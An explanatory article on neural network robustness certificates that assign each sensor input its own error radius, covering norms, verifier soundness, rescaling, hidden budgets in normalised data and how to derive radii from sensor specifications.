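# Neural network robustness certificates with a separate error budget for each sensor input

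## What does a robustness certificate guarantee?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every data point within a stated distance of one particular data point. Engineers want such proofs because even an accurate network can react badly to tiny changes in the data it reads. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace this concern to work by Szegedy and colleagues, who changed the label a network gave an image by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In a self-driving car, such a failure could mean a missed pedestrian. Programs that look for robustness proofs are called verifiers, and their developers have held a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020.

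### Local robustness

For verification, a trained network is a fixed function f that maps a vector of n numbers to a vector of m numbers by alternating weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions. Each of the n numbers is an input, such as one sensor reading, and the whole vector of n inputs is a data point.

The networks in ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They have five inputs, which give the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that the system issues the advisory with the lowest output. Most classifiers pick the highest, but the argument is the same either way. A regression network returns a quantity instead of a choice. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues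 (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe three such networks from Collins Aerospace, which estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor measurements.

Write x̂ for the measured data point and ε for the radius, the largest perturbation under consideration. Local robustness is then a statement about every data point x whose distance from x̂ is at most ε:

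- For a classifier, f gives x the same label as x̂.
- For a regression network, f(x) differs from f(x̂) by no more than a tolerance δ.

If an engineer sets δ to ten flights, the estimated remaining life must stay within ten flights of the original estimate for every x in the permitted set.

Verifiers usually express "same label" as a condition on a number. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) subtracts each rival class's score from the correct class's score and keeps the smallest difference. The property holds as long as this difference stays above zero. Its value at x̂ is the margin, which is how far the difference can fall before the label might change.

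If a sensor is off by no more than ε, the true value lies in the permitted set around its reading. A certificate for that set means that a perfect sensor would have led to the same label, or to nearly the same estimate.

A certificate guarantees that the network gives the same label across the whole set around x̂, but that label may be wrong. If the network misclassifies x̂, it can make the same mistake throughout the set and still be certified. Zhou and colleagues rule this out by requiring the correct label, which somebody has to know. The guarantee is also local. An engineer who certifies a thousand recorded data points has guarantees only for the sets around those points, and the next reading in service will probably be a new data point. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats checks on a sample of data points as an estimate of the network's robustness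 elsewhere, with no guarantee for unchecked sets. Proving robustness around every possible data point at once, known as global robustness, is much harder, and the verifiers that attempt it cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can.

### The square and the circle

Two definitions of distance are common. The maximum norm is the size of the largest change to any single input. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

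With two inputs, we can plot the data points on a plane with x̂ at the centre and one input on each axis. Under the maximum norm, the points within ε of x̂ form a square with sides of length 2ε. Under the Euclidean norm, they form a circle of radius ε, which fits inside the square and touches it at four points. Mathematicians call both shapes balls, even though the square has corners, and these balls are uniform because they treat every input alike.

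The square and the circle differ at the square's corners, where both readings are wrong by the full ε at once. Each corner is 1.41ε from the centre, so it lies outside the circle. With n inputs, the distance to a corner is √n times ε. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so its corners are about 55ε away. A value of ε is therefore close to meaningless unless the certificate also names the norm.

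The shape of the region affects the guarantee, even for the same network and data point. Suppose the margin at x̂ is 1, and the score difference falls by 2 for each unit the first input drops and by 1 for each unit the second input rises. In the square, the score difference is smallest at a corner, where it is 1 − 3ε, so the label is safe for any ε below 0.33. In the circle, the smallest score difference is 1 − 2.24ε, so the label is safe up to about 0.45.

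The maximum norm usually suits sensors better than the Euclidean norm, because two instruments can both have their largest error at the same moment. It allows each reading to be off by up to ε, whatever the error in the other. Under the Euclidean norm, if the first reading is off by ε, the second has to be exact.

### Tests, attacks and proofs

A test runs the network on a finite number of data points and leaves infinitely many unchecked. An attack search is a test that chooses its points more carefully. It works out which direction makes the score difference shrink fastest, moves that way and repeats, often from many random starting points. If it finds a data point in the set with the wrong label, that counterexample proves the network is not robust on the set, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. If the search finds no counterexample, one may still exist.

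Zhou and colleagues showed directly that a network can have counterexamples that strong attacks fail to find. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify data points chosen in advance and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and with a second suite of attacks, and kept only the 206 counterexamples that the attacks missed. These were hard to find because the misclassified regions were very thin, not because the inputs had many dimensions, since some of the networks had only ten inputs. In one network with ε = 0.5, the average counterexample was 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified data point.

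A proof covers all the points at once, without trying any of them. In the toy case above, the formula 1 − 3ε gives a bound that holds everywhere in the square. Verifiers compute similar bounds for real networks, where the nonlinear functions make the arithmetic much harder. A verifier can return three answers: the property holds, the property fails, or unknown.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. When a sound verifier reports that a property holds, it holds for every data point in the set, including those no attack would ever try. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a looser definition of completeness, which only requires a verifier to return "true" whenever the property is true. The paper points out that an attack search that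 returns "true" whenever it finds no attack meets this definition, even though its "true" proves nothing because the search is not sound.

An incomplete verifier's "unknown" means that its bounds were too loose to decide, not that a counterexample exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in the 2026 competition, runs an attack, then tries bounds that need little computation, then stops. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 544 proofs in the main track, against 1,982 for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. So at least 1,438 properties were true even though SuperSimple did not prove them. Much of the winner's advantage comes from branch and bound, which splits a hard question into smaller ones until the bounds suffice.

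A complete verifier, though, is guaranteed to settle a question only if it has enough time. The problem is NP-complete, as *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) notes, so the worst-case running time of every known method rises steeply as networks grow. To find hard questions, one of the competition's organisers gave α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, 60,000 robustness questions about images and 1,000 seconds for each. It ran out of time on 2,994, so the answers for those data points are still unknown.

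A verifier that is sound on paper can still produce false proofs if its software has bugs. Zhou and colleagues used planted counterexamples to expose false proofs from three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. For two of the three, the cause was a shared library that handled one type of network layer incorrectly, and its developers have since fixed the bug. The competition penalizes wrong answers heavily, deducting 150 points for each, while a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 and "unknown" earns none.

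The other gap, between exact and rounded arithmetic, is harder to close. Proofs treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but a deployed network rounds its calculations, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that use rounding differences to detect where they are running and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier the team tested. In a network built without malicious intent, the discrepancy is probably tiny and matters mainly where the score difference is very close to zero.

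### Why one radius became standard

The custom of giving every input the same radius comes from work on images, and the definition of local robustness does not require it. Digital images commonly store each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every input lies between 0 and 1. A radius of 1/255 then means one brightness step for every pixel and every colour. Because the inputs share a unit and a range, and usually come from a single camera, there is little reason to treat one pixel differently from its neighbour.

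Those radii are still standard. The hard image questions in the 2026 competition use 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. Chen and Liu's survey assumes that all data have already been scaled to between 0 and 1, and it explains the maximum norm as a way to limit the change in pixel values. Even papers that consider sensors tend to use the same setup. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) lists sensor noise among the reasons to care about local robustness, then adopts the maximum norm because earlier research did. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) estimate the largest provable ε separately for each image, but all the pixels within an image share it.

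Using a single radius for every input is a habit, though a sensible one for images, and the tools also allow a separate range for each input. The engineers behind the ACAS Xu collision avoidance software wrote properties that set a separate interval for each of its five measurements. A language benchmark in the same competition, safeNLP, uses boxes with unequal sides because they fit its data more closely than cubes do.

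A single error budget for all inputs stops being sensible when they are measured in metres, degrees and metres per second. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) proposed perturbation bounds as "a formal interface between sensor sets" and networks, so that one team could choose the sensors while another designed the classifier. But its bound limits the sum of the changes over all inputs, which means adding metres to degrees if the inputs have different units. A uniform ball has a similar problem. With ε = 1, it allows an error of one metre and an error of one degree, but if the distance input is changed to kilometres, the same ε allows an error of a thousand metres.

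Scaling every input to run from 0 to 1 gets rid of the units. It does not make the instruments equally accurate. Take three inputs with invented but unremarkable figures:

| Input | Full range | Largest sensor error | Error allowed at ε = 0.00075 | Error allowed at ε = 0.00333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 20,000 m | 15 m | 15 m | 67 m |
| Bearing | 360° | 0.5° | 0.27° | 1.2° |
| Speed | 300 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 1 m/s |

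The smaller radius matches the distance sensor but is too small for the other two, so a certificate at that radius omits some bearing and speed errors that those sensors can make. The larger radius covers every error the sensors can make, but it also includes distance errors more than four times the sensor's maximum. The verifier may then fail to find a proof or return a counterexample with a distance error of 60 metres, which this sensor cannot produce.

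## How does a separate radius for each input change the guarantee?

No single radius fits the three sensors in the table above, but a certificate can use a different radius for each. A per-input budget is a vector ε = (ε_1, ..., ε_n), where ε_i is the radius for input i. The certificate covers every data point in which each input i lies within ε_i of its measured value.

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, define the set as

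{x̂ + ε ⊙ v : ‖v‖_p ≤ 1}

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and p selects the norm. The set contains every point obtained by taking a vector v from the ball of radius 1, multiplying its first entry by ε_1, its second by ε_2 and so on, and adding the result to the measured data point x̂. Under the maximum norm (p = ∞), each entry of v can take any value from −1 to 1 regardless of the others, so the set contains exactly the data points x with |x_i − x̂_i| ≤ ε_i for every input i.

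With two inputs, this is a rectangle 2ε_1 wide and 2ε_2 high. Under the Euclidean norm (p = 2), it is an ellipse that touches the rectangle at the middle of each side. If the radii are equal, the rectangle becomes a square and the ellipse a circle, so the uniform ball is a special case. The rest of the definition of local robustness is unchanged, and the margin at x̂ does not depend on the radii.

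Separate radii matter most to sensor suppliers. The interface that Cheng and colleagues proposed between sensors and network becomes one error limit per instrument, in the instrument's own unit. The maker of the speed sensor promises an error of at most 1 metre per second and does not need to know how anyone weighs errors in metres against errors in degrees.

### Exactly known inputs and one-sided errors

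Some inputs have no error, such as the coordinates of a goal chosen by the robot's own software. An input like this gets a radius of zero, which flattens the rectangle into a line segment. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) defines the same set by dividing each perturbation by its radius, so it needs a limit to handle zeros. Liu and colleagues' formula multiplies by the radius, so it doesn't need one.

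A third notation uses weights. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, require ‖Ωδ‖_p ≤ ε, where δ is the vector of perturbations and Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal, input i has radius ε/Ω_ii, so a larger weight means a smaller radius. One of their applications is malware detection, where an attacker cannot change certain properties of a program without breaking it. For example, a malicious Android app that needs permission to read the phone's location has to keep that permission. These properties should have radius zero, but a weight of zero would remove their limit, so δ has to exclude them.

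A zero radius is a strong assumption, and researchers sometimes make it for reasons unrelated to sensors. *DeepSafe* (2017) searches an ACAS Xu network for counterexamples. The network's developers advised that a valid counterexample should share three of its five inputs (the other aircraft's heading and both speeds) with nearby, correctly classified data points. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) repeats an earlier ACAS Xu experiment that varies distance and bearing by up to 5% of their ranges (roughly 3,000 feet and 18 degrees) and gives the other inputs a zero radius. Aircraft also measure headings and speeds with some error, which a certificate with those zero radii would not cover.

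An input can also have different radii upward and downward. In *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, Li, Ji and colleagues replace the vector ε with two vectors, ε⁻ for decreases and ε⁺ for increases:

{x̂ + ε⁻ ⊙ min(t, 0) + ε⁺ ⊙ max(t, 0) : ‖t‖_p ≤ 1}

Their example is a classifier with a single input between 0 and 1, whose label changes just above 0.5. At a data point of 0.3, the largest symmetric interval with a constant label runs from 0.1 to 0.5, because the label change above the point limits the radius on both sides. With a separate radius for each side, the interval runs from 0 to 0.5.

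Sensor errors can also be one-sided. Suppose a range finder can overestimate a distance, because an echo arrives late, but never underestimate it. The true distance is then at or below the reading, so the input needs a downward radius and an upward radius of zero. The two are easy to confuse because the radius runs in the opposite direction to the error. Physical limits can also reduce a radius. If a speed sensor with an error of up to 1 m/s reads 0.4 m/s, the downward radius is only 0.4 m/s because speed cannot be negative.

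Under the maximum norm, error limits that differ above and below the reading are easy to handle. An interval from 3 below the reading to 1 above it has radius 2 and is centred 1 below the reading. An engineer can therefore move the centre and use ordinary radii, as long as the verifier still compares every label with the label at x̂, not the one at the new centre.

### A worked example with three sensors

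Suppose a classifier's score difference is linear, so that each input raises or lowers it by a fixed amount per unit. These amounts are the weights, and they measure the network's sensitivity to each input. The margin is 2.0, so the label stays the same as long as the score difference falls by less than 2.0. The error bounds come from the sensors.

| Input | Weight | Sensor error bound | Largest fall in score |
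|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.05 per metre | 10 m | 0.50 |
| Speed | 0.4 per m/s | 2.5 m/s | 1.00 |
| Bearing | 0.1 per degree | 0.5° | 0.05 |
| All three together | | | 1.55 |

In the worst case, all three sensors have their maximum error at once, each in its more harmful direction. The score difference then falls by 1.55, which is less than 2.0, so the property holds for the whole budget. The distance sensor has by far the largest error in raw numbers, but the speed sensor accounts for almost two thirds of the fall.

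For any linear score, the largest possible drop under the maximum norm is the sum of ε_i|w_i| over all inputs, where w_i is the weight of input i. Under the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of (ε_i w_i)², here 1.12, which is smaller because the ellipse leaves out the corners of the box. Everett and colleagues apply the same formulas to real networks by first finding a linear function that never exceeds the network's output on the set of allowed inputs.

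If the same classifier is certified with a single radius r, that radius applies to the raw numbers in metres, metres per second and degrees. The weights add up to 0.55, so the score difference falls by up to 0.55r, and the proof works only for r below about 3.6. The distance sensor needs a radius of 10, at which the score difference could fall by 5.5, far more than the margin.

The arithmetic for a linear score is exact, so a weak verifier did not cause this failure. The uniform ball of radius 10 does contain counterexamples, but these sensors cannot produce any of them. The worst errors in distance and bearing together lower the score difference by 0.55, and changing the label takes a further drop of 1.45. That would require a speed error of 3.6 m/s, but the speed sensor is never off by more than 2.5 m/s.

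### Which certificates imply which?

Uniform and per-input certificates are related in a way that lets an engineer reuse some existing results. If the smallest radius in the budget is ε_min and the largest is ε_max, the per-input set contains the uniform ball of radius ε_min and lies inside the uniform ball of radius ε_max. This is because moving every input by at most ε_min keeps each one within its own radius, and an input within its own radius has moved by at most ε_max.

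A proof of robustness over a set of inputs also covers every subset of it. A uniform certificate at the largest radius, ε_max, therefore implies the per-input certificate, which in turn implies a uniform certificate at the smallest radius, ε_min.

The argument works for the other norms too. Multiplying each entry of v by the matching entry of ε multiplies the norm of v by at most ε_max, which gives the outer containment. Dividing each entry of a perturbation by the matching entry of ε multiplies its norm by at most 1/ε_min, which gives the inner containment. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) uses the inner containment for ellipsoids, where the radius of the largest ball that fits inside equals the shortest half-axis.

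Neither implication works in reverse. With budgets of 10 m, 2.5 m/s and 0.5°, the per-input property holds but the uniform property at ε_max = 10 fails. If the distance sensor could instead be off by 20 m, the uniform property at ε_min = 0.5 would still hold easily, with a fall of 0.275. But the per-input property would fail, because the worst fall would be 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.05 = 2.05.

Uniform results can therefore settle the per-input question in some cases and not in others:

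| Uniform result | Per-input property |
|---|---|
| Proof at ε_max | Holds |
| Counterexample at ε_max | Undecided, unless the counterexample lies within the budget |
| Proof at ε_min | Undecided |
| Counterexample at ε_min | Fails |

When a verifier rejects a uniform property, as in the second row, it returns a specific data point that is worth checking against the sensor error bounds. If each input is within its own radius, the network also violates the per-input property. If not, the per-input property may or may not hold, and the engineer has to run the verifier again on the smaller set.

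Many pairs of certificates cannot be ranked. Eiras and colleagues count one certificate as superior to another only if its region contains the other's. In the example, neither the uniform ball of radius 3.6 in raw units nor the per-input set contains the other. The ball includes speed errors of 3.6 m/s, which are outside the per-input set, but not the distance errors of 10 m that the set allows. The ball has nearly four times the volume, though calculating it means multiplying metres by degrees, and it still doesn't cover the distance sensor's errors. Volume is therefore a poor guide to whether a certificate suits a set of sensors, although some methods search for the region with the largest volume.

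### Rescaling makes unequal radii equal

The difference between unequal and equal radii depends on the units. Define a new network g by

g(v) = f(x̂ + ε ⊙ v)

The inputs of g have no units. An entry of 1 means the corresponding sensor is wrong by its full error bound, and an entry of 0 means the reading is exact. As v ranges over the ball of radius 1, x̂ + ε ⊙ v ranges over exactly the per-input set. So f has the per-input property at x̂ if and only if g has the uniform property at zero with radius 1.

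The new network g differs from f only in its first layer. If the first layer of f computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants, the first layer of g uses W with each column i multiplied by ε_i, and replaces b with Wx̂ + b. If an input's radius is zero, its column becomes all zeros and g doesn't depend on that input. Everett and colleagues make the same substitution in their derivation.

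In the worked example, the rescaled weights are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.05. The largest provable uniform radius in the new units is 2.0/1.55, or about 1.29, which means that all three sensor errors could grow together by about 29% before the label might change. The corresponding figure in raw units, 3.6, can't be interpreted this way.

Per-input budgets therefore need no new theory of robustness. Any theorem about uniform balls applies to them after rescaling, and so in principle does any verifier. Conversely, every uniform certificate is a per-input certificate in some other system of units, with a budget that its users may never have examined.

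### The hidden budgets in normalised data

Engineers usually normalise measurements such as metres and degrees before giving them to a network, often by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its range. The documentation of DNNV, a software framework for verifying networks, describes this step for ACAS Xu. After this scaling, a uniform radius gives each input a physical radius proportional to its range.

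A copy of an ACAS Xu network file on auro.re lists the ranges, so the hidden budget is easy to work out for a radius of 0.01:

| Input | Range in the file | Error allowed at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 60,261 ft | 603 ft |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 360° | 3.6° |
| Heading of the other aircraft | 360° | 3.6° |
| Own speed | 1,100 ft/s | 11 ft/s |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 1,200 ft/s | 12 ft/s |

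These radii reflect the situations the network has to handle, not the accuracy of any instrument. The two speeds get nearly the same radius, although an aircraft can probably measure its own speed much better than another aircraft's. Bearing and heading get identical radii because both span a full circle.

The physical error that a radius allows depends on how the inputs are scaled. In an early test, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked an ACAS Xu network at five data points, using the maximum norm and radii from 0.01 to 0.1. If 0.1 refers to normalised inputs, as seems likely, it allows errors of about 6,000 feet in distance and 36 degrees in bearing. In raw units, it would allow errors of about an inch and, because the angles are in radians, almost 6 degrees.

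The three-sensor example also fails on normalised data, but for a different reason. If the ranges are 1,000 m, 50 m/s and 360°, the weights per unit of range are 50, 20 and 36, which add up to 106. The largest provable uniform radius is then 2.0/106, or 0.019 of each range.

| Input | Share of range the sensor needs | Error allowed at 0.019 | Sensor error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.010 | 19 m | 10 m |
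| Speed | 0.050 | 0.94 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Bearing | 0.0014 | 6.8° | 0.5° |

In raw units, the certificate could not cover the distance sensor's errors. With rescaled inputs, it cannot cover the speed sensor's errors, which need a radius of 0.05 of that sensor's range. The certificate uses about a third of the margin on bearing errors more than 13 times larger than the bearing sensor can make, and the distance radius is nearly twice what it needs to be. The network and the sensors have not changed, and the property still holds for the errors that the sensors can actually make.

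Hidden budgets can also change unintentionally. If new training data extend the distance range from 1,000 m to 2,000 m, the same normalised ε allows twice the distance error, although the sensor is the same. A single extreme value in a recording is enough to cause this. The problem is milder for image data. Liu and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1, so a radius of 0.1 is about 13 brightness steps, whereas on the more common scale from 0 to 1 it is about 25. Publishing the radii in physical units alongside the normalised ε would remove the ambiguity with almost no extra work.

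### A radius for each data point is a different idea

Much of the literature lets the radius vary between data points but uses the same radius for every input within a data point. Chen and Liu describe a data point's certified radius as related to its distance from the nearest decision boundary, where the label changes. A data point far from the boundary has a larger radius than one close to it.

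The *Reluplex* test is an example. For three of the five data points, Katz and colleagues proved robustness at every radius they tried, up to 0.1. For the other two, the largest safe radius was between 0.025 and 0.05. They conclude that acceptable thresholds will have to be set individually for each data point, but distance and speed had the same radius as each other at each of the five points.

The two kinds of radius also usually play different roles. A radius for a data point is normally found by search and describes the network's robustness near that point. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, a 2026 paper, describes the standard procedure, which tries a radius, then a larger or smaller one depending on the result, and closes in on the largest that a verifier can prove. For a sensor budget, the engineer fixes the radius beforehand to reflect the instruments'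 error, and the verifier checks only whether the network tolerates it.

Radii can vary both between inputs and between data points. ANCER fits a separate region to each data point, and the radius within that region can differ for each input. Sensor budgets may need to vary in both ways too, since many range finders become less accurate with distance, so the radius for the distance input would depend on the reading.

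### The case for keeping the uniform ball

A single radius makes benchmarks easy to compare. A typical competition problem in the *VNN-COMP 2024 Report* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) consists of a classifier, one image, one ε and a time limit. Two verifiers that attempt it check the same property, and a reader can directly compare "robust at 0.03" with "robust at 0.05" if the scaling and the norm are the same.

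With a single radius, the sets of allowed inputs are also nested, which saves computing time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* uses this nesting to reuse facts that a verifier learned at a larger radius when checking smaller ones. The sets for two arbitrary budgets might not be nested, but an engineer can fix the proportions of a budget and search for the largest factor by which it can grow while the guarantee still holds. This gives nested sets and a single number again. The 1.29 in the worked example is such a factor.

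A more serious concern is that every extra radius gives someone another value to adjust to get the answer they want. In the example with the 20 m distance sensor, the property fails with a fall of 2.05. Lowering the claimed speed error from 2.5 to 2.3 m/s reduces the fall to 1.97, so the property is certified even though the network is no safer. Such an adjustment would be hard to spot with hundreds of inputs, and a single ε leaves much less room for it.

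Changing the shape of the set can affect the results more than retraining the network. Erdemir and colleagues tried to certify a network that detects spammers on Twitter, using data from 1,000 spammers. On the same network, they certified 34.7% of the spammers with the uniform ball and 80.2% with a set shaped by the spread and correlations of the data. Retraining the network against perturbations from the data-shaped set raised the figure for the uniform ball only to 43.0%.

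The network was the same for the first two figures, so the rise from 34.7% to 80.2% comes from certifying it against a different set of perturbations, although the paper presents the higher rates as better certification. The new set may well be the right one for spam, where an attacker cannot change each property of an account independently. But a certified percentage means little without the radii, and unequal radii need a justification that does not depend on whether the proof succeeds. A sensor's specification can serve as that justification because it exists before anyone runs the verifier.

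The remaining argument for the uniform ball is that a generous radius might cover some attacks that exceed a sensor's normal error. A position receiver may be accurate to 10 m under normal conditions, but someone who transmits a false signal can shift its reading much further. Everett and colleagues use separate symbols for the perturbation an adversary can cause and the perturbation the defender assumes, and their guarantees hold only when the two match. A certificate based on sensor accuracy therefore gives no assurance against an attacker who can exceed it.

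This is a good reason not to treat a sensor budget as a defence against attack, but a weak reason to make the radii equal, because attackers can also change some inputs more than others. In Erdemir and colleagues' malware experiments, successful attacks padded files with extra bytes, which changed only three groups of the detector's 2,381 input features. Similarly, someone who can fake a position signal by a kilometre may have no access to the speed sensor. Describing this attacker also takes a per-input budget, with a radius of 1,000 m for position and only the ordinary sensor error for speed.

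## How does a sensor's specification become a radius?

A sensor budget needs the largest plausible difference between each instrument's reading and the true value. Manufacturers often specify this error in parts, such as noise, drift and a percentage of the range, which the engineer must combine. A sensor's sensitivity, despite its name, is usually not a measure of error.

### What "sensitivity" means

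The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) defines an instrument's sensitivity as the change in its reading divided by the change in the quantity it measures. If a thermometer's output rises by 10 millivolts for each degree Celsius, its sensitivity is 10 mV/°C. The entry *sensitivity of a measuring system* in IUPAC's dictionary of chemical terms describes this ratio as the slope of the calibration curve. Engineers often call it gain.

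Dividing a sensor's electrical noise by its gain gives the error in the measured quantity. A thermometer with a gain of 10 mV/°C and 1 mV of noise is off by 0.1 °C. A second thermometer with a gain of 50 mV/°C and 10 mV of noise is off by 0.2 °C, so it needs a radius twice as large even though it is five times as sensitive. Higher gain helps if the noise enters after the sensor, for example in an amplifier, because the same noise in millivolts then corresponds to fewer degrees. Gain can also change with the quantity being measured. If the first thermometer's gain drops to 5 mV/°C at high temperatures, its 1 mV of noise becomes an error of 0.2 °C.

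People also use "sensitive" loosely to describe an instrument that detects small changes, or one that is accurate. Metrologists use other terms when discussing the detection of small changes, such as resolution and dead band. NPL India defines the dead band as the widest interval over which a quantity can change without a detectable change in the reading. None of these terms means accuracy. A thermometer that detects a change of 0.01 °C can still read 2 °C too high.

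A neural network's sensitivity is how strongly its output reacts to a change in one input. In the earlier three-sensor example, the score's sensitivity to speed was 0.4 per m/s. This depends only on the network, so a better speed sensor wouldn't change it. Confusingly, metrologists also use the term "sensitivity coefficient" for how much a calculated result changes with each of its inputs, which is much closer to the network's sensitivity than to the thermometer's. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), a workshop on AI in November 2025 concluded that the two fields need a shared terminology.

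### Why the radius has to come from the sensor

A sensor's radius should come from its specification, not from the network's sensitivity to that input. In the three-sensor example, the margin was 2.0 and the weights were 0.05 per metre, 0.4 per m/s and 0.1 per degree. Suppose an engineer sets small radii where the network is sensitive and large ones where it is not, by giving each input a third of the margin and dividing by its weight. The radii come out just under 13.3 m, 1.67 m/s and 6.7°, and the certificate passes whatever the sensors' actual errors are.

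The certificate was bound to pass because the engineer calculated the radii from the margin. If retraining doubles the weight on speed to 0.8, the same rule halves the speed radius to 0.83 m/s and the certificate passes again, even though the network is now more sensitive to speed errors and the sensor can still be off by 2.5 m/s. With radii taken from the sensors (10 m, 2.5 m/s and 0.5°), the score could fall by 0.5 + 2.0 + 0.05 = 2.55. This exceeds the margin, so the proof correctly fails.

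A team can also tune a radius gradually, making a small cut after each failed run, like the earlier one from 2.5 to 2.3 m/s. Checking the final proof won't reveal this, because the proof is valid for the set it covers. The team can guard against it by fixing the radii before the first run and changing them later only on new evidence about the sensor.

Knowing how much error a network tolerates is still useful. Cheng and colleagues describe their perturbation bound as "a maximum tolerable bound on possible sensor errors" and stress that it is a property of the network itself. Someone then has to compare it with the errors the sensors actually make. Many verification papers don't make this comparison because they aren't about a particular instrument. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for example, describes ε only as "a small positive real".

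Making every radius very large to be safe is also a poor solution. The standard reference on measurement error, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), usually known as the GUM, recommends realistic values instead of "safe" ones, because exaggerated uncertainty can lead people to buy needlessly expensive instruments or throw away good products. With a certificate, an exaggerated radius can make the proof fail because of errors that the sensor can't make. Anyone who wants a safety factor can apply it to the realistic figure afterwards and state it openly, so that others can remove it.

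### The parts of a sensor's error

A radius has to cover several kinds of error:

- **Resolution.** If a digital reading moves in steps of 1 m, the true distance can be up to 0.5 m either side of it.
- **Noise.** Repeated readings of the same quantity differ. JCGM gives an illustration with 20 temperature readings whose standard deviation is 1.49 °C, while the uncertainty of their average is only 0.33 °C. A network that reads one value at a time faces the larger figure.
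- **Bias.** A constant offset or a wrong scale factor affects every reading, so averaging doesn't remove it. Engineers should correct a known bias instead of widening the radius to cover it, but the correction has an uncertainty of its own.
- **Drift.** The bias can change as the instrument ages. Comparing the average of the first half of a long test with that of the second half gives a simple check for drift during the test.
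- **Temperature effects.** The accuracy on a datasheet may apply only under reference conditions, such as a laboratory at 23 °C. The rated operating conditions, under which the sensor is designed to work, can be much broader.
- **Calibration uncertainty.** A laboratory calibrates a sensor against a better instrument, which has some error too. The uncertainty grows with every step from the national standard down to the sensor.

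These errors come in different forms. A noise figure may be a standard deviation, while a drift figure may be an absolute limit. To combine them, JCGM first converts each one into a standard uncertainty, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation:

| Form of the stated error | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| k standard deviations | Stated value ÷ k |
| Interval with 95% confidence | Half-width ÷ 1.96 |
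| Interval with 99% confidence | Half-width ÷ 2.58 |
| Limits of ±a, nothing else known | a ÷ 1.73 |
| Limits of ±a, values near the centre more likely | a ÷ 2.45 |
| Digital steps of size d | 0.29d |

The conversions for confidence intervals assume that the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). When a specification gives only limits, JCGM treats every value between them as equally likely, which gives the factor of 1.73 (the square root of 3).

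Multiplying a standard uncertainty by a coverage factor turns it back into an interval. A factor of 2 gives about 95% confidence and a factor of 3 about 99%, as long as the errors are roughly Gaussian and the standard deviation is well known. Often the standard deviation is not well known. If it is estimated from ten readings, for example, it is itself uncertain by about 24%, and 95% confidence requires a factor of 2.26.

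If the manufacturer guarantees an error of at most a, and there are no other errors to combine with it, the radius is a without these conversions. Dividing by 1.73 and then multiplying by 2 would give 1.15a, which includes errors that the manufacturer has ruled out.

### Adding worst cases or adding squares

Take a range finder with these invented figures:

| Component | Available information | Standard uncertainty | Largest error |
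|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Steps of 1 m | 0.29 m | 0.5 m |
| Noise | Standard deviation of 2 m | 2.00 m | 4.0 m (two standard deviations) |
| Calibration | ±2 m with 95% confidence | 1.02 m | 2.0 m |
| Drift | At most ±3 m | 1.73 m | 3.0 m |
| Temperature | At most ±2 m | 1.15 m | 2.0 m |

Adding up the largest errors gives a radius of 11.5 m. JCGM's method is to square the standard uncertainties, add them and take the square root, which gives 3.08 m. Multiplying this by a coverage factor of 2 gives a radius of about 6.2 m. This radius is smaller than the first because independent errors seldom all reach their largest values in the same direction.

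Engineers should not mix the two columns. Applying the root-sum-square formula to the largest errors gives 5.8 m, which is neither a limit nor an interval with a known confidence level. Engineers also have to avoid counting an error twice. For instance, if the noise figure comes from readings that the instrument had rounded to whole metres, it already includes some of the resolution error.

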